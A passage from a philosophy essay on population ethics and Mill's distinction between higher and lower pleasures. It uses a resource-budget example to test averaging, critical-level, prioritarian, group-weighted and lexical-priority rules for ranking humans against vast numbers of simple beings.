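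In the budget example, ten humans score 10 × (50 − a) and a thousand simple beings score 1,000 × (1 − a), where a is the average, so the simple beings score higher whenever a is below about 0.505. The average could easily be that low if most of the lives ever lived belong to small animals. A planner who adopted averaging to avoid creating simple beings would then create them anyway, because so many already exist.

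### Counting only beings who exist anyway

A planner might instead refuse to give any credit for creating new beings. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". One way to turn this into a rule is to add up satisfaction only over E, the set of beings who exist whichever option the planner takes:

W = Σ uᵢ, for i in E

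If ten humans are already alive, a planner deciding whether to replace them with simple beings has to count what the humans would lose but can't count what the simple beings would gain, so the humans stay. If nobody is alive yet, E is empty and every plan scores zero, so the rule gives no guidance. The rule makes no difference in the case of the soul in heaven, because the soul will exist whether it becomes Haydn or the oyster.

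The protection is also short-lived, because the next generation of humans doesn't exist yet. Hong (2024) points out in *Group prioritarianism* that views of this type give no reason to create a human rather than a super-beneficiary. Once super-beneficiaries are alive, their satisfaction counts in full.

Greaves objects with cases in which a choice affects only future people. Suppose one policy leads to a population in bliss and another to a different population, of the same size, in hell. Nobody exists in both futures, so the rule ranks them as equal, and so does counting only people alive today. A third version counts everyone who actually exists at some time, so its ranking depends on what the planner does. If the choice is between bliss for one population and mediocre lives for another, a planner who brings about the mediocre lives has done the better thing under this version, because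 the blissful people never exist.

Adding a third option can also reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose option A gives Xavier 49 units and Yasmin 50, and option B gives Xavier 50 and Yasmin 1. Both people exist in both options, so both count, and A wins by 99 to 51. If we add option C, in which Yasmin is never born, she no longer exists in every option. Her satisfaction therefore doesn't count, and B beats A by 50 to 49.

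Some philosophers accept this and argue that the ranking of two outcomes may depend on what else is available. Others hold that outcomes with different populations can't be compared. They can't call such outcomes equally good, because adding a person with 5 units and adding the same person with 100 would then each be as good as adding nobody, and therefore as good as each other. Incomparability avoids that contradiction, but it has serious drawbacks. Hong notes that a world in which super-beneficiaries have replaced humanity would then be no worse than one in which humans survive. Greaves adds that the planner couldn't even object to creating one extra person whose existence turned everyone else's life from bliss to hell.

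### A level that each life must exceed

Critical-level rules go back to adding, but subtract a fixed amount c for each life:

V = Σᵢ (uᵢ − c)

A life improves the world if its satisfaction is above c and makes the world worse if it is below c, even if the life is pleasant for the one who lives it. In the budget example, a simple being uses 1 unit of resource and contributes 1 − c, while a human uses 100 and contributes 50 − c. Humans are the better use of the budget when (50 − c)/100 is greater than 1 − c, which happens when c is above 50/99, or about 0.505. With c at 2, every simple being lowers the score by 1, so no number of them could make up for losing a human.

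Setting c at 2 stops that crowd from outscoring the humans, but it doesn't stop a slightly happier crowd. If an engineer raised the simple beings from 1 unit to 3 at no extra cost, a thousand of them would outscore ten humans by 1,000 to 480. More generally, for any excellent population, there is a larger one that scores higher even though all its members are barely above c.

Raising the critical level c makes the lives just above it better, but brings back the Sadistic Conclusion in a worse form. With c at 10, a thousand contented simple beings with a welfare of 1 each score −9,000. Ten humans in agony, at −500 each, score −5,100, so on this view the planner should choose the humans in agony. Parfit (2016) grants that a vast population just above the level would be much less repugnant if the lives there were, as Broome supposes, "reasonably good". But making those lives reasonably good requires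 a higher c, which makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

A critical level for whole lives doesn't exclude the oyster, which can pass any level by living long enough. Subtracting 2 units from every year would exclude it, because each of its years would then count as a loss. But a mildly pleasant year of human retirement would also count as a loss, so the planner would have a reason to cut the retirement short.

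A single critical level also seems crude when species differ so much in how much satisfaction a life can hold. If the planner sets the level for humans, nearly every insect's life counts as a loss. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that the view faces problems whether it uses one level for all species or a separate level for each.

Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, examine separate levels for humans and for another species, such as insects. They describe two bad results:

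- In the animal repugnant conclusion, for any number of very happy humans, some number of insects with barely positive lives would be better.
- In the animal sadistic conclusion, one human with a life worse than nothing is better than a large crowd of insects with lives worth living, and remains better however much the crowd grows.

They prove that if the two levels differ and neither is negative, the rule implies at least one of these results. If the insects' level is zero, enough insects outweigh any human population. If it is above zero, adding an insect whose welfare is between zero and that level counts as a small loss, and enough of these losses outweigh a human's misery.

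Earlier defenders of such rules gave humans the higher level because humans can care about their own past and future. Cato and Ishida doubt this choice. They imagine the Eloi, humans with much lower cognitive capacity, and find it implausible that a life at some middling level of welfare would be worth more for one of the Eloi than for an ordinary human. They would rather give insects the higher level and accept the sadistic result. Either way, two beings with equal satisfaction contribute different amounts because of their species, which is very close to ranking kinds.

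Since the 1980s several philosophers, including Gustaf Arrhenius in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), have proved that no formula can meet certain short lists of plausible conditions. Typically, the ranking must avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, and must never put an unequal population above an equal one that is the same size and has more total welfare. Greaves notes that anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives escapes all the theorems at once. But that is little use to a planner who changed the sum to avoid a vast crowd of barely satisfied beings.

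### Priority to worse-off groups

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Prioritarianism reflects this by putting each individual's welfare through a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, before adding. In the budget example, this raises the simple beings' total from twice the humans' total to about fourteen times. Ten humans come to 10 × √50, about 71, and a thousand simple beings come to 1,000 × √1, or 1,000. The gap widens because the square root shrinks large amounts within one life much more than small amounts spread over many.

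Hong looks for a rule that counts only welfare and still opposes replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much welfare. Maximising total welfare, maximising average welfare and giving priority to worse-off individuals would all favour the exchange. It would be an improvement even if welfare above the best human level counted for nothing, because ten lives counted at that level would replace one.

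Hong's solution is to apply the slowly rising function to groups:

O = g(w_s) + g(w_h)

w_s and w_h are the total welfare of the super-beneficiaries and of the humans. If g is the square root, the best plan gives humans about 0.1 percent of all resources, because they are a thousand times less efficient. If g is the natural logarithm, humans get half. A logarithm turns the thousandfold advantage into a constant added to the score, which has no effect on how best to divide the resources. A crowd of simple beings would also form one group, so extra members would add less and less, and humans would keep a share. The rule has no bearing on the oyster, since a single life contains no groups.

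The idea draws on ordinary judgements about fairness. Suppose a planner can protect the last 100 polar bears, who would have 5 units of welfare a year each, or build a mall that gives 1,000 people an extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would save the bears. They might cite the value of biodiversity, but Hong explains their choice as fairness to a worse-off group.

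Treating groups this way has strange effects on the individuals in them. Hong imagines a few very rich royals and an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the masses have more welfare in total, they count as the better-off group, and the rule can favour creating one more royal with a merely okay life over doubling the welfare of each of the masses. Hong suggests measuring a group's welfare by something like Hurka's variable-value rule, or else accepting the result. A rule that always favoured the masses might take resources from humans and give them to insects, while one that always favoured the few would give them to super-beneficiaries.

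History also matters on Hong's view. Parfit objected that averaging makes the case for having children depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. In Hong's version, a planner has a chocolate bar to give to one of two equally well-off people, an Egyptian and a non-Egyptian, and should give it to the non-Egyptian if the Egyptians' ancient golden age put their group ahead. Hong welcomes this result because it makes sense of reparations. Counting the past seems fair for recent injustices, but it is harder to accept for the chocolate bar.

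The bigger problem is how to draw the groups. If all beings belong to one group, the planner maximises the plain sum again. If each being is its own group, the rule becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and the simple beings win by an even wider margin. Splitting a group also raises the score. A population with 1,000 units scores √1,000, about 32. If its rulers slightly oppress bald people, making them a separate group with 499 units while everyone else has 500, the score rises to about 45.

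Hong blocks this by treating populations with different groups as incomparable. The new oppression then doesn't improve the world, but Hong admits that it doesn't make the world worse either. Under the same principle, the planner has no reason to create super-beneficiaries. Once they exist, the two groups can be compared, and letting humanity die out makes the world worse.

### Pleasures that only repeat earlier ones

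Most of these rules leave the eternal oyster ahead of Haydn because they change how lives combine, while the oyster wins by adding up moments. Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, suggests that a pleasure may add to a lifetime only if something about how it feels is new. Someone who watches the same silly sitcom again and again may laugh as hard each time, but the extra viewings seem a waste of time. A simple formula for this view is:

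L = Σ_q s(q)

L is the value of a life, q ranges over the different pleasures in it, and s(q) is the satisfaction from the first occurrence of q. Repeated pleasures add nothing. If the oyster's drunken warmth is worth 1 unit the first time, its life is still worth 1 unit after a billion years, and the value of Haydn's life exceeds that almost at once.

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) answers the old charge that hedonism is a philosophy of swine partly by emphasising the diversity of pleasures, which doesn't require ranking friendship above beer. Each friend, discovery or great novel brings pleasures unlike the last, whereas most beers bring the same pleasure again.

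*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues against the view with a dilemma about pain. If repeated pains keep making a life worse while repeated pleasures add nothing, the theory treats pleasure and pain in implausibly different ways. If repeated pains don't matter either, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than one of eternal suffering. After two people have each felt a certain pleasure and a certain pain once, one could feel that pleasure for ever and the other that pain for ever, and neither life would change in value.

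Bramble's wording allows a milder view, on which repeated pleasures add little rather than nothing. If each repetition counts a thousandth as much as the first pleasure, a long enough oyster life still has the higher total. If each counts half as much as the one before, the oyster's total never exceeds 2 units. But halving repeated pains in the same way would put a low limit on how bad endless torture could be, which is hardly better than ignoring the repetitions.

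A rule that rewards variety within a life also doesn't limit the number of lives. Each of a thousand simple beings feels its pleasure for the first time, so the total is still 1,000. A planner could count only pleasures that are new to the world, but then someone's first love would add nothing if anyone had ever felt the same. A planner could also easily satisfy the rule for the oyster by giving its bath a slightly different scent each day. Whether that provides a million pleasures or one depends on how different two feelings must be before the second counts as new.

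### Where one kind ends and another begins

The same question arises for any rule that gives diminishing returns to each kind of satisfaction. One of the simplest adds the square roots of each kind's total:

V = Σₖ √Sₖ, where Sₖ = eₖxₖ

xₖ is the amount of resource spent on kind k, and eₖ is the satisfaction that each unit of resource yields. In the budget example, e is 0.5 for humans and 1 for simple beings. A little more resource for kind k raises V at the rate √eₖ / (2√xₖ). In the best plan this rate is the same for every kind, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving resources from one to another. The rates are equal when xₖ is proportional to eₖ. Humans therefore get 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third of the budget, enough for about three humans alongside 667 simple beings.

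This rule ranks no kind above another. A hundred units of either human or simple satisfaction add 10 to V. In the best plan, an extra unit of human satisfaction adds more to V than an extra unit of simple satisfaction, but only because humans have the smaller total. It would add less if they had the larger total.

Suppose a biologist discovers that the simple beings belong to two equally efficient species whose pleasures feel slightly different. If the planner treats these pleasures as two kinds, humans get 0.5/(0.5 + 1 + 1), or one fifth, even though no being's satisfaction or efficiency has changed.

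| How the planner divides the beings | Humans' share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Everyone in one kind | 0 |
| Humans, simple beings | 1/3 |
| Humans, two kinds of simple being | 1/5 |
| Humans, ten kinds of simple being | 1/21 |
| Two kinds of human, simple beings | 1/2 |

Replacing the square root with a logarithm would give each kind an equal share of the budget, so the human share would drop from a half to a third when the simple beings are split into two kinds. Biologists have named about a million species of insect. If each species counted as a kind, humans would get about a millionth of the budget with the logarithm, and less with the square root.

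The planner also has an incentive to find new kinds. The highest possible V is the square root of the budget times the sum of the eₖ, which is about 39 with two kinds and 50 with three. The planner could therefore raise V by breeding a new variety of simple being, or by reclassifying existing ones, without making anyone better off.

Hong suggests that a good dividing line between groups should help to explain large differences in welfare. This criterion would separate humans from super-beneficiaries, but it gives no reason to split two equally contented species. Hong doesn't strictly require it, because minorities can be distinct groups even when they are as well off as everyone else. Hong also argues that deciding which groups matter requires judgements about which allocations are better. If so, the planner needs some view of how much humans should get before deciding whether the simple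 beings are one kind or two. Although the square-root formula treats every kind alike, changing only the list of kinds can move the human share from nothing to almost everything.

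## Mill's test of asking people who know both pleasures

A planner who wants to rank kinds of satisfaction needs a way to tell which are better. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. He thought a utilitarian could consistently rank pleasures by quality, since people consider quality as well as quantity when they value other things, and he saw no reason to treat pleasure differently.

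Mill wrote a few paragraphs of argument, not a set of instructions, but they amount to a procedure:

1. Take two pleasures.
2. Find competent judges, people who have experienced both and are equally able to appreciate and enjoy both.
3. Ask which they prefer, leaving aside moral obligation and consequences.
4. If "all or almost all" of them have "a decided preference" for one, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides.
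5. Ask whether they would still prefer it if it brought more discontent, and whether they would refuse to give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". If so, it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters.

Mill stated the result of this test without polling anyone. He called it "an unquestionable fact" that people who know both kinds of pleasure prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, by which he meant intellect, imagination and moral feeling. He wrote that few people would agree to become an animal in return for a full supply of animal pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if persuaded that the fool was more satisfied. He made an exception for people so unhappy that they would change places with almost anyone. He thought a sense of dignity best explained the refusal, and concluded that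 "it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied".

Mill defended relying on a panel of judges by arguing that measuring the quantity of pleasure also requires one, because only people who have felt two pains can say which is more acute.

On the usual reading, the judges' preference doesn't make a pleasure better. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), compares the judges to a jury, whose verdict may be final and still be wrong. He suggests that Mill could rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, by which larger panels are more likely to reach the right verdict if judges are more often right than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If each judge has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But adding more judges doesn't help if they all share a prejudice.

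### How much better a higher pleasure is

Mill's readers disagree about what it would imply if people who know both pleasures preferred poetry to push-pin. The philosopher Jonathan Riley, whom Hauskeller quotes, thinks higher pleasures are "infinitely more pleasant" than lower ones. Any amount of poetry would then give more pleasure than any finite amount of push-pin.

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, saw nothing incoherent in a pleasure of this sort. It would only simplify hedonists' calculations, since they could ignore the lesser pleasures whenever a greater one was at stake. But he thought that in ordinary planning people assume a finite ratio between any two pleasures.

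Following the infinite reading as advice leads to an austere life. Crisp, in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), imagines choosing between reading Hegel and drinking a gin and tonic. If the pleasure of philosophy always counts for more, the reader should continue with Hegel as long as it gives more than trivial enjoyment, and have the gin only when too tired to read. Crisp suspects that Mill leaned towards this view, but finds it too extreme, because it seems quite rational to give up one Jane Austen novel, *Northanger Abbey*, for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure while keeping all the others.

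Saunders thinks that Mill allowed quality and quantity to trade off. He compares pleasure to wine. Someone who cares only about wine may prefer a glass of excellent wine to a bottle of poor wine, but would probably take a bottle of slightly inferior wine over a thimbleful of the better one. In *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, Saunders describes quality as value per unit of quantity, which gives a simple formula:

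V = q × a

Here a is the amount of pleasure, which depends on its intensity and duration, and q is its quality. Saunders points out that Mill mentions a "rule for measuring [quality] against quantity", which would be unnecessary if higher quality always outweighed greater quantity.

On this reading, the fifth step of the procedure is a conditional. If judges wouldn't give up the preferred pleasure for any quantity of the lesser one, the difference in quality must be enormous, but Mill doesn't claim that they always refuse this trade. Saunders gives the example of a committee comparing philosophers' publications. Edmund Gettier published one very influential paper in 1963 and nothing else of note. The committee might prefer someone with many papers that were only slightly worse, but no number of papers at the level of an average undergraduate would persuade it to rank their author above Gettier.

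The two readings give different results for Haydn and the oyster. In the earlier example, the oyster's total pleasure matched Haydn's after 77,000 years. If each unit of Haydn's pleasure counted a thousand times as much as the oyster's, the oyster would still catch up, but after 77 million years. Haydn stays ahead for ever only if no amount of oyster pleasure can match his. Mill's judges can't establish that, because he asks them only about amounts of pleasure they are capable of experiencing. They might report that poetry is better than a lifetime of push-pin, but none of them has experienced a billion years of either.

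On Crisp's own reading, how pleasant an experience is depends on its quality, or nature, as well as its intensity and duration, and some differences in nature are too great for any intensity or duration to make up. A single pleasure of Haydn's, such as conducting a symphony at his own degree ceremony in Oxford, would then be worth more than any amount of the oyster's pleasure. Crisp adds that a person could believe that quality matters, and that Haydn's life was many thousands of times as good as the oyster's, without believing that it was infinitely better.

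Crisp and Saunders agree that "higher" is a relative term, like "taller". Crisp would prefer the taste of a cappuccino at a certain café to any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, but wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino. The judges therefore have to compare pleasures pair by pair, and a planner can't sort pleasures into two fixed classes and count only one of them.

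### The dilemma about quality

Suppose the judges prefer an hour of poetry to an hour of push-pin. If they find the poetry more pleasant, Bentham could agree with them, and the planner only has to count it as more pleasure. If they don't find it more pleasant, they must prefer it for some other reason, so pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well. Victorian and Edwardian critics of Mill thought that he had to accept one of these results, and that either would defeat his proposal.

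Sidgwick argued that all pleasures have pleasantness in common, so anyone who wants only pleasure must choose the more pleasant. Choosing a less pleasant pleasure because it is nobler introduces "a non-hedonistic ground of preference". He allowed that a hedonist can call some pleasures inferior in kind because pain accompanies or follows them. A hedonist can also say that a strong sensation is less pleasant than a subtle one, but both judgements are about amounts of pleasure.

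T. H. Green asked how a difference in kind could make one pleasure better than another if pleasure is the standard for everything good. F. H. Bradley's objection should worry a planner most. He argued that if a little of a higher pleasure conflicts with a lot of a lower one, nobody can weigh them against each other without a common measure: "You must go to quantity or nothing". G. E. Moore, quoted in Fletcher (2008), held that anyone who takes quality into account no longer believes that pleasure alone is good as an end. Moore added that a person who valued only colour would have no reason to prefer red to blue. Fletcher thinks it is misleading to treat these as a single objection, because the critics made several distinct ones.

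Mill lived until 1873 and saw some of the early criticism, but he never defended or clarified the doctrine, according to *J. S. Mill's Language of Pleasures* (1992), so later philosophers have had to reply for him.

Crisp replies that the critics beg the question by assuming that only intensity and duration can make an experience more pleasant. If the nature of an experience can too, a higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, and a lower one might never match it, however intense or long it became. Mill could say that the nature of an experience just does matter, as Bentham would have to say about intensity. Crisp admits that Mill's account is still incomplete. If being noble can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, it is hard to see why it adds no value to an experience that nobody enjoys.

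The claim that higher pleasures are simply more pleasant also has a problem. The philosopher Henry West suggested that some experiences feel better without being more intense. Hauskeller doubts that anyone really finds reading Mill more pleasant than an orgasm. People may sometimes prefer the reading, but for other reasons.

Saunders relies on the wine lover, who cares about nothing but wine and yet prefers good wine to bad. This example shows that such preferences are consistent, but perhaps not that the wine lover cares only about wine. Someone who picks a small glass over a large bottle seems to care about flavour as well. E. F. Carritt, another critic whom Saunders quotes, compared Mill to a man who says, "I care for nothing but money, but it must be honestly come by", when such a man also cares about honesty.

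Hauskeller complains that Mill never explains what quality is. If you ask which car is best and someone tells you it's the one that car dealers drive, you still don't know what makes it good. Saunders answers that "quality" is shorthand for the features that make a pleasure better, mainly its use of higher faculties, so chess is higher than draughts and draughts higher than push-pin. He connects this with John Rawls's claim that people enjoy using their abilities more when the activity is more complex. But if people enjoy chess more than push-pin, chess may just give them a greater amount of pleasure, which Bentham could have accepted.

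The information the resulting theory requires matters more to a planner than whether the theory still counts as hedonism. A follower of Bentham needs to know how much pleasure each person gets. A follower of Saunders's Mill also needs to know q for each pleasure, and ranks kinds of pleasure by using q to value some more than others when the amounts are equal.

### Feldman's adjusted hedonism

The American philosopher Fred Feldman builds this ranking into his theory openly. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), he treats pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased about something, and not as a sensation. In one version of the theory, the value of a pleasure depends on how much of it there is and on how far its object deserves to be enjoyed. A simple formula for this is:

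V = Σ dⱼaⱼ

Each j is an episode of pleasure, aⱼ is its amount and dⱼ is a weight for the worth of what the person enjoys. In the earlier example of the town, push-pin gave 2,000 units of pleasure and poetry gave 1,000. If poetry has a weight of 1 and push-pin a weight of 0.4, push-pin's total falls to 800 and the planner chooses poetry.

Feldman can call this a form of hedonism because nothing counts unless somebody takes pleasure in it. If a is zero, the whole term is zero, however worthy the object. Moore's objection therefore doesn't show that the theory is inconsistent, but Sidgwick's point still holds, since d measures something other than pleasure. The theory is also quite close to an objective list theory, because it holds that friendship and knowledge deserve to be enjoyed more than push-pin. The difference is that, on this theory, friendships and knowledge that a person doesn't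 enjoy add no value.

Someone also has to choose the weights. Mill's judges could help if they were willing to say how much of one pleasure they would trade for another. If they were indifferent between 10 units of pleasure from poetry and 25 from push-pin, poetry's weight would be two and a half times push-pin's, which would give Bradley the common measure he demanded. But as long as the weights are finite and the oyster's is above zero, a long enough oyster life still has more value than Haydn's life.

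### Who counts as a competent judge

Mill gives two explanations for why people who know both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower. Some give in to temptation, for example by damaging their health for a sensual pleasure even though they know health is the greater good. Others have lost the ability to enjoy the higher kind. Mill calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and thinks that in most young people it soon dies if their work and company give them no chance to use it.

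Hauskeller considers this circular. If preferring beer to Mozart is a sign of weakness or lost capacity, only people who prefer Mozart can be competent judges, so their verdict is not evidence that Mozart is better. He also finds it odd that Mill lets the majority decide, because the judges should agree once the planner has removed everyone whose judgement is distorted. If they can still disagree, Mill has no reason to assume that the majority will favour Mozart.

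The planner can break the circle by checking each judge's competence before hearing their verdict. Crisp suggests that a competent judge of Hegel has enjoyed reading him, with some understanding and curiosity. It isn't enough to enjoy the book because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer, or to prefer it only to staring out of a window. None of these conditions depends on whether the judge prefers Hegel to whisky, so the verdict remains open. Saunders accepts that if competent judges wouldn't give up sex for opera, Mill's theory doesn't imply that anyone should. Saunders adds that sex may not be a single kind of pleasure, since a one-night stand and intimacy in a long relationship may involve very different faculties.

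Independent conditions can still produce a lopsided panel. Suppose a thousand people try opera, a hundred come to love it, and ninety of those prefer it to good food. Nearly everyone enjoys food, so the panel consists of the hundred opera lovers, and opera wins with 90 percent of the vote. The other nine hundred have no vote because they never enjoyed opera enough to qualify. The result can't show whether they missed something, as Mill would say, or whether opera appeals strongly to a minority.

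Education and class affect who qualifies for the panel. Mill says people lose their intellectual tastes because they lack the time or opportunity to indulge them, so a panel in his England would have consisted largely of people with leisure. Mill began Greek at the age of three, and reading Wordsworth later helped him recover from a depression. Saunders replies that Mill's own tastes count as only one vote. But judges with similar upbringings may share prejudices, in which case even a large majority is weak evidence.

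Crisp quotes Alan Ryan, a biographer of Mill's ideas, who doubts that one person can judge both kinds of pleasure. Ryan argues that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist can't appreciate a debauched life, and a sensualist leafing through Hume can't appreciate philosophy. Crisp thinks this is true of some people but not all, since many philosophers he knows enjoy physical pleasures perfectly well.

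Crisp also gives two replies to the charge of elitism. The theory might be true even if it is unpalatable, and it values the enjoyment of philosophy, so people who don't enjoy philosophy gain nothing from having it forced on them. The second reply also applies to forcing poetry on push-pin players, but they could still lose funding. If an opera lover's enjoyment counts for more than an equal amount of a push-pin player's, a planner with a limited budget has a reason to spend it on the opera lover.

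### What people actually choose

There is little experimental evidence on whether people who enjoy both kinds of pleasure choose the higher one. Philosophers on both sides mostly rely on their own preferences and on guesses about other people's. Crisp would "undoubtedly" choose the pleasure of reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of the mild pleasure of a gentle massage. Hauskeller is "quite sure" that most people would take unlimited sexual pleasure over Mozart.

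Hauskeller argues from everyday behaviour that people who enjoy good books do not always prefer intellectual pleasures. Good books are easy to find, so if these people always preferred intellectual pleasures, they would hardly ever have sex, yet even academics have sex. This counts against the view that intellectual pleasures take strict priority in each choice, but it fits Saunders's reading that a large amount of a lesser pleasure can outweigh a little of a better one. It may also fit Mill's distinction between what people choose on a given evening and what they prefer on reflection.

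A choice between whole lives might reveal a more settled preference. Hauskeller imagines a fairy godmother who offers him endless sexual pleasure if he never reads another book. He would refuse. She then offers him every book ever written, and time to read them, if he gives up all bodily pleasures. He would almost certainly refuse that too. He wants both, which doesn't show that either is better.

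Kristin Schaupp made a similar objection in *Books before Chocolate?* (2013), one of the papers that Saunders answers. People who refuse to give up reading for any amount of chocolate may just want some of each. Suppose that h hours of any one pleasure are worth √h to someone who has 100 hours to fill. Fifty hours of reading and fifty of chocolate are worth about 14, while a hundred hours of either alone are worth 10. This person won't give up either pleasure for any amount of the other that fits in the 100 hours, even though the same formula applies to both.

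Saunders agrees that a fair test must compare some reading with some chocolate, not compare having both with having only chocolate. He thinks that the wording of Mill's test allows for this, but that some of Mill's examples don't. In one, an intelligent person who became a fool would lose a whole range of pleasures while keeping the ones that fools enjoy. Saunders concedes that Mill was perhaps wrong to move from comparing two pleasures to comparing two ways of life.

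To run the test properly, an experimenter would recruit people who enjoy both pleasures, offer them equal amounts of each, and repeat the choice on different days so that a passing mood didn't decide the result. Making the amounts equal would be the hardest part, because the experimenter can time how long a pleasure lasts but has to rely on participants' ratings of its intensity. People who think more highly of poetry may rate it as more intense for that reason. The ratings would still be good enough if, as Saunders tentatively suggests, people can't be wrong about how intense their own pleasures are, only about which are better.

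### No judge has been a contented pig

Such an experiment would compare human pleasures with one another. Mill claims more when he writes that the pig knows only its own side of the question and the human being knows both. Humans know what it is like for a human to eat when hungry, but no human has eaten as a pig does, without human memories, expectations and boredom. Crisp makes a related point about a dog that likes whisky. Its owner can compare the whisky with others and think about how people make it, and so seems to get a different pleasure from the same drink. Nobody meets Mill's own requirement for comparing a human life with a pig's, let alone an oyster's.

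In the myth of Er, at the end of Plato's *Republic*, the dead choose their next lives. Hauskeller points out that they don't choose as Mill would expect. Orpheus chooses to become a swan, Ajax a lion and Agamemnon an eagle, because they have had enough of being human.

Hauskeller argues that even if every human judge refused to become a pig, this wouldn't answer the critics who called utilitarianism a philosophy for swine. Mill explains the refusal by a sense of dignity, which he calls an essential part of happiness for those in whom it is strong. This gives such people a good reason not to become pigs, but a pig without that sense doesn't miss it. So the refusal doesn't show that a human life is nobler, which was the critics' claim. Hauskeller concludes that if it matters whether the happy being is a human or a pig, hedonism is false, because it holds that only happiness matters.

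Saunders replies that Mill wanted to show that a utilitarian could believe some pleasures are better than others. Mill's opponents already believed this, so he wasn't trying to prove it. Saunders compares him to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who grants that a foetus is a person and argues that abortion can be permissible anyway, so she shouldn't be criticised for failing to prove that a foetus is a person.

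This is a plausible account of what Mill was doing, but it doesn't help the planner in the budget example, who has to choose between ten humans and a thousand simple beings and can't assume that human pleasures are superior. Mill's judges might give the planner an exchange rate between poetry and push-pin, but they couldn't say whether the same rate applies between a human's pleasure and a simple being's, because none of them has experienced pleasure as a simple being does.

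## What weights, ceilings and absolute priority do to the total

Suppose a planner has somehow settled that human satisfaction is better in kind than the satisfaction of simple beings. The planner can write this into the objective as a weight, a ceiling or absolute priority, and the choice affects who gets the budget. In the budget example, a human uses 100 of the 1,000 units of resource and yields 50 units of satisfaction, while a simple being uses 1 unit and yields 1. The table gives the best plan under each rule, before and after an engineer reduces the resource a simple being uses from 1 unit to 0.1.

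| Rule | Simple being costs 1 | Simple being costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 simple beings | 10,000 simple beings |
| Human satisfaction counts tenfold | 10 humans | 10,000 simple beings |
| At most 100 units from simple beings count | 9 humans, 100 simple beings | 9 humans, 100 simple beings |
| Human satisfaction has absolute priority | 10 humans | 10 humans |

A finite weight on human welfare only changes how efficient simple beings must be before the planner switches to them. With a weight of 10, each unit of resource spent on humans adds 10 × 50/100 = 5 to the score. Each unit spent on simple beings adds 1/c, where c is the amount of resource each being needs, so the planner switches to simple beings when c falls below 0.2. For any weight w, the switch comes when c falls below 2/w, so each time an engineer halves c, the planner would have to double w to keep the humans.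 On Schwitzgebel's assumptions about yayflies, which gave 10,000 human lifetimes of expected pleasure for the resources needed for one, only a weight above 10,000 would protect humans.

A weight of a billion would be safer. But if it applied to pain as well, the planner would spare one human a headache even if that meant 999 million simple beings each suffered just as much as the human would have.

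With a ceiling, simple beings can't crowd out humans even if each needs fewer resources. They reach the ceiling using less of the budget, which leaves more for everyone else, although the 90 units saved here aren't quite enough for a tenth human. The drawback is that the 101st simple being adds nothing to the total, even though its satisfaction feels just like that of the first hundred.

A gentler version counts every extra unit, but each for less than the one before, so the total approaches a limit without reaching it. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith describes this for headaches. One headache has a value of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on towards −2. If a death also has a value of −2, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently. The eleventh person's headache counts about a thousandth as much as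 the first person's, though it hurts just as much.

A planner who gives humans absolute priority keeps all ten humans whatever else is lost, and considers simple beings only when two plans do equally well for humans. With a budget of 1,050 units, this planner would create ten humans and use the remaining 50 units for 50 simple beings. The simple beings get those units only because each human life in the example requires a fixed amount. If the spare 50 units could make one human even slightly happier, the simple beings would get nothing.

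### When no amount of a lesser good is enough

An ordering of goods is Archimedean if enough of any lesser good matches any amount of a greater one. The name comes from a property of numbers, that any positive number added to itself enough times will reach any larger number. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate the idea with holidays in *Value Superiority* (2015). Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would probably choose Copenhagen if it came with enough extra days.

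Any finite weight leaves the ordering Archimedean, meaning that enough simple beings can still outweigh any finite number of humans. If human satisfaction counts tenfold, ten humans contribute 5,000 points to the total, and 5,001 simple beings contribute more.

Philosophers who deny that all goods are like this distinguish two relations:

- A higher good is strongly superior to a lower one if one unit of it is better than any number of units of the lower.
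- It is weakly superior if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the lower.

Absolute priority makes humans strongly superior to simple beings, whereas the ceiling of 100 makes them only weakly superior. Under the ceiling, 100 simple beings are better than one human, who yields 50 units, but three humans yield 150 and are better than any number of simple beings.

The distinction goes back to the philosopher James Griffin, who defended the weak relation in 1986. He suggested that fifty years with satisfying relationships, some understanding and the chance to accomplish something could be better than any number of years only just worth living. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson 2021) cites a similar claim about populations by Noah Lemos, that a million excellent human lives are better than any number of worm-like creatures' lives,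 each with a few seconds of pleasure.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that superiority can enter when moments add up to the pleasure in a life, when pleasures add up to how well the life goes, or when lives add up to the value of a population. A planner could accept it at one of these steps without accepting it at the others. Superiority within a life would rank Haydn's life above the oyster's, but it wouldn't stop the planner from replacing ten humans with a thousand simple beings, because that choice depends on how different lives add up.

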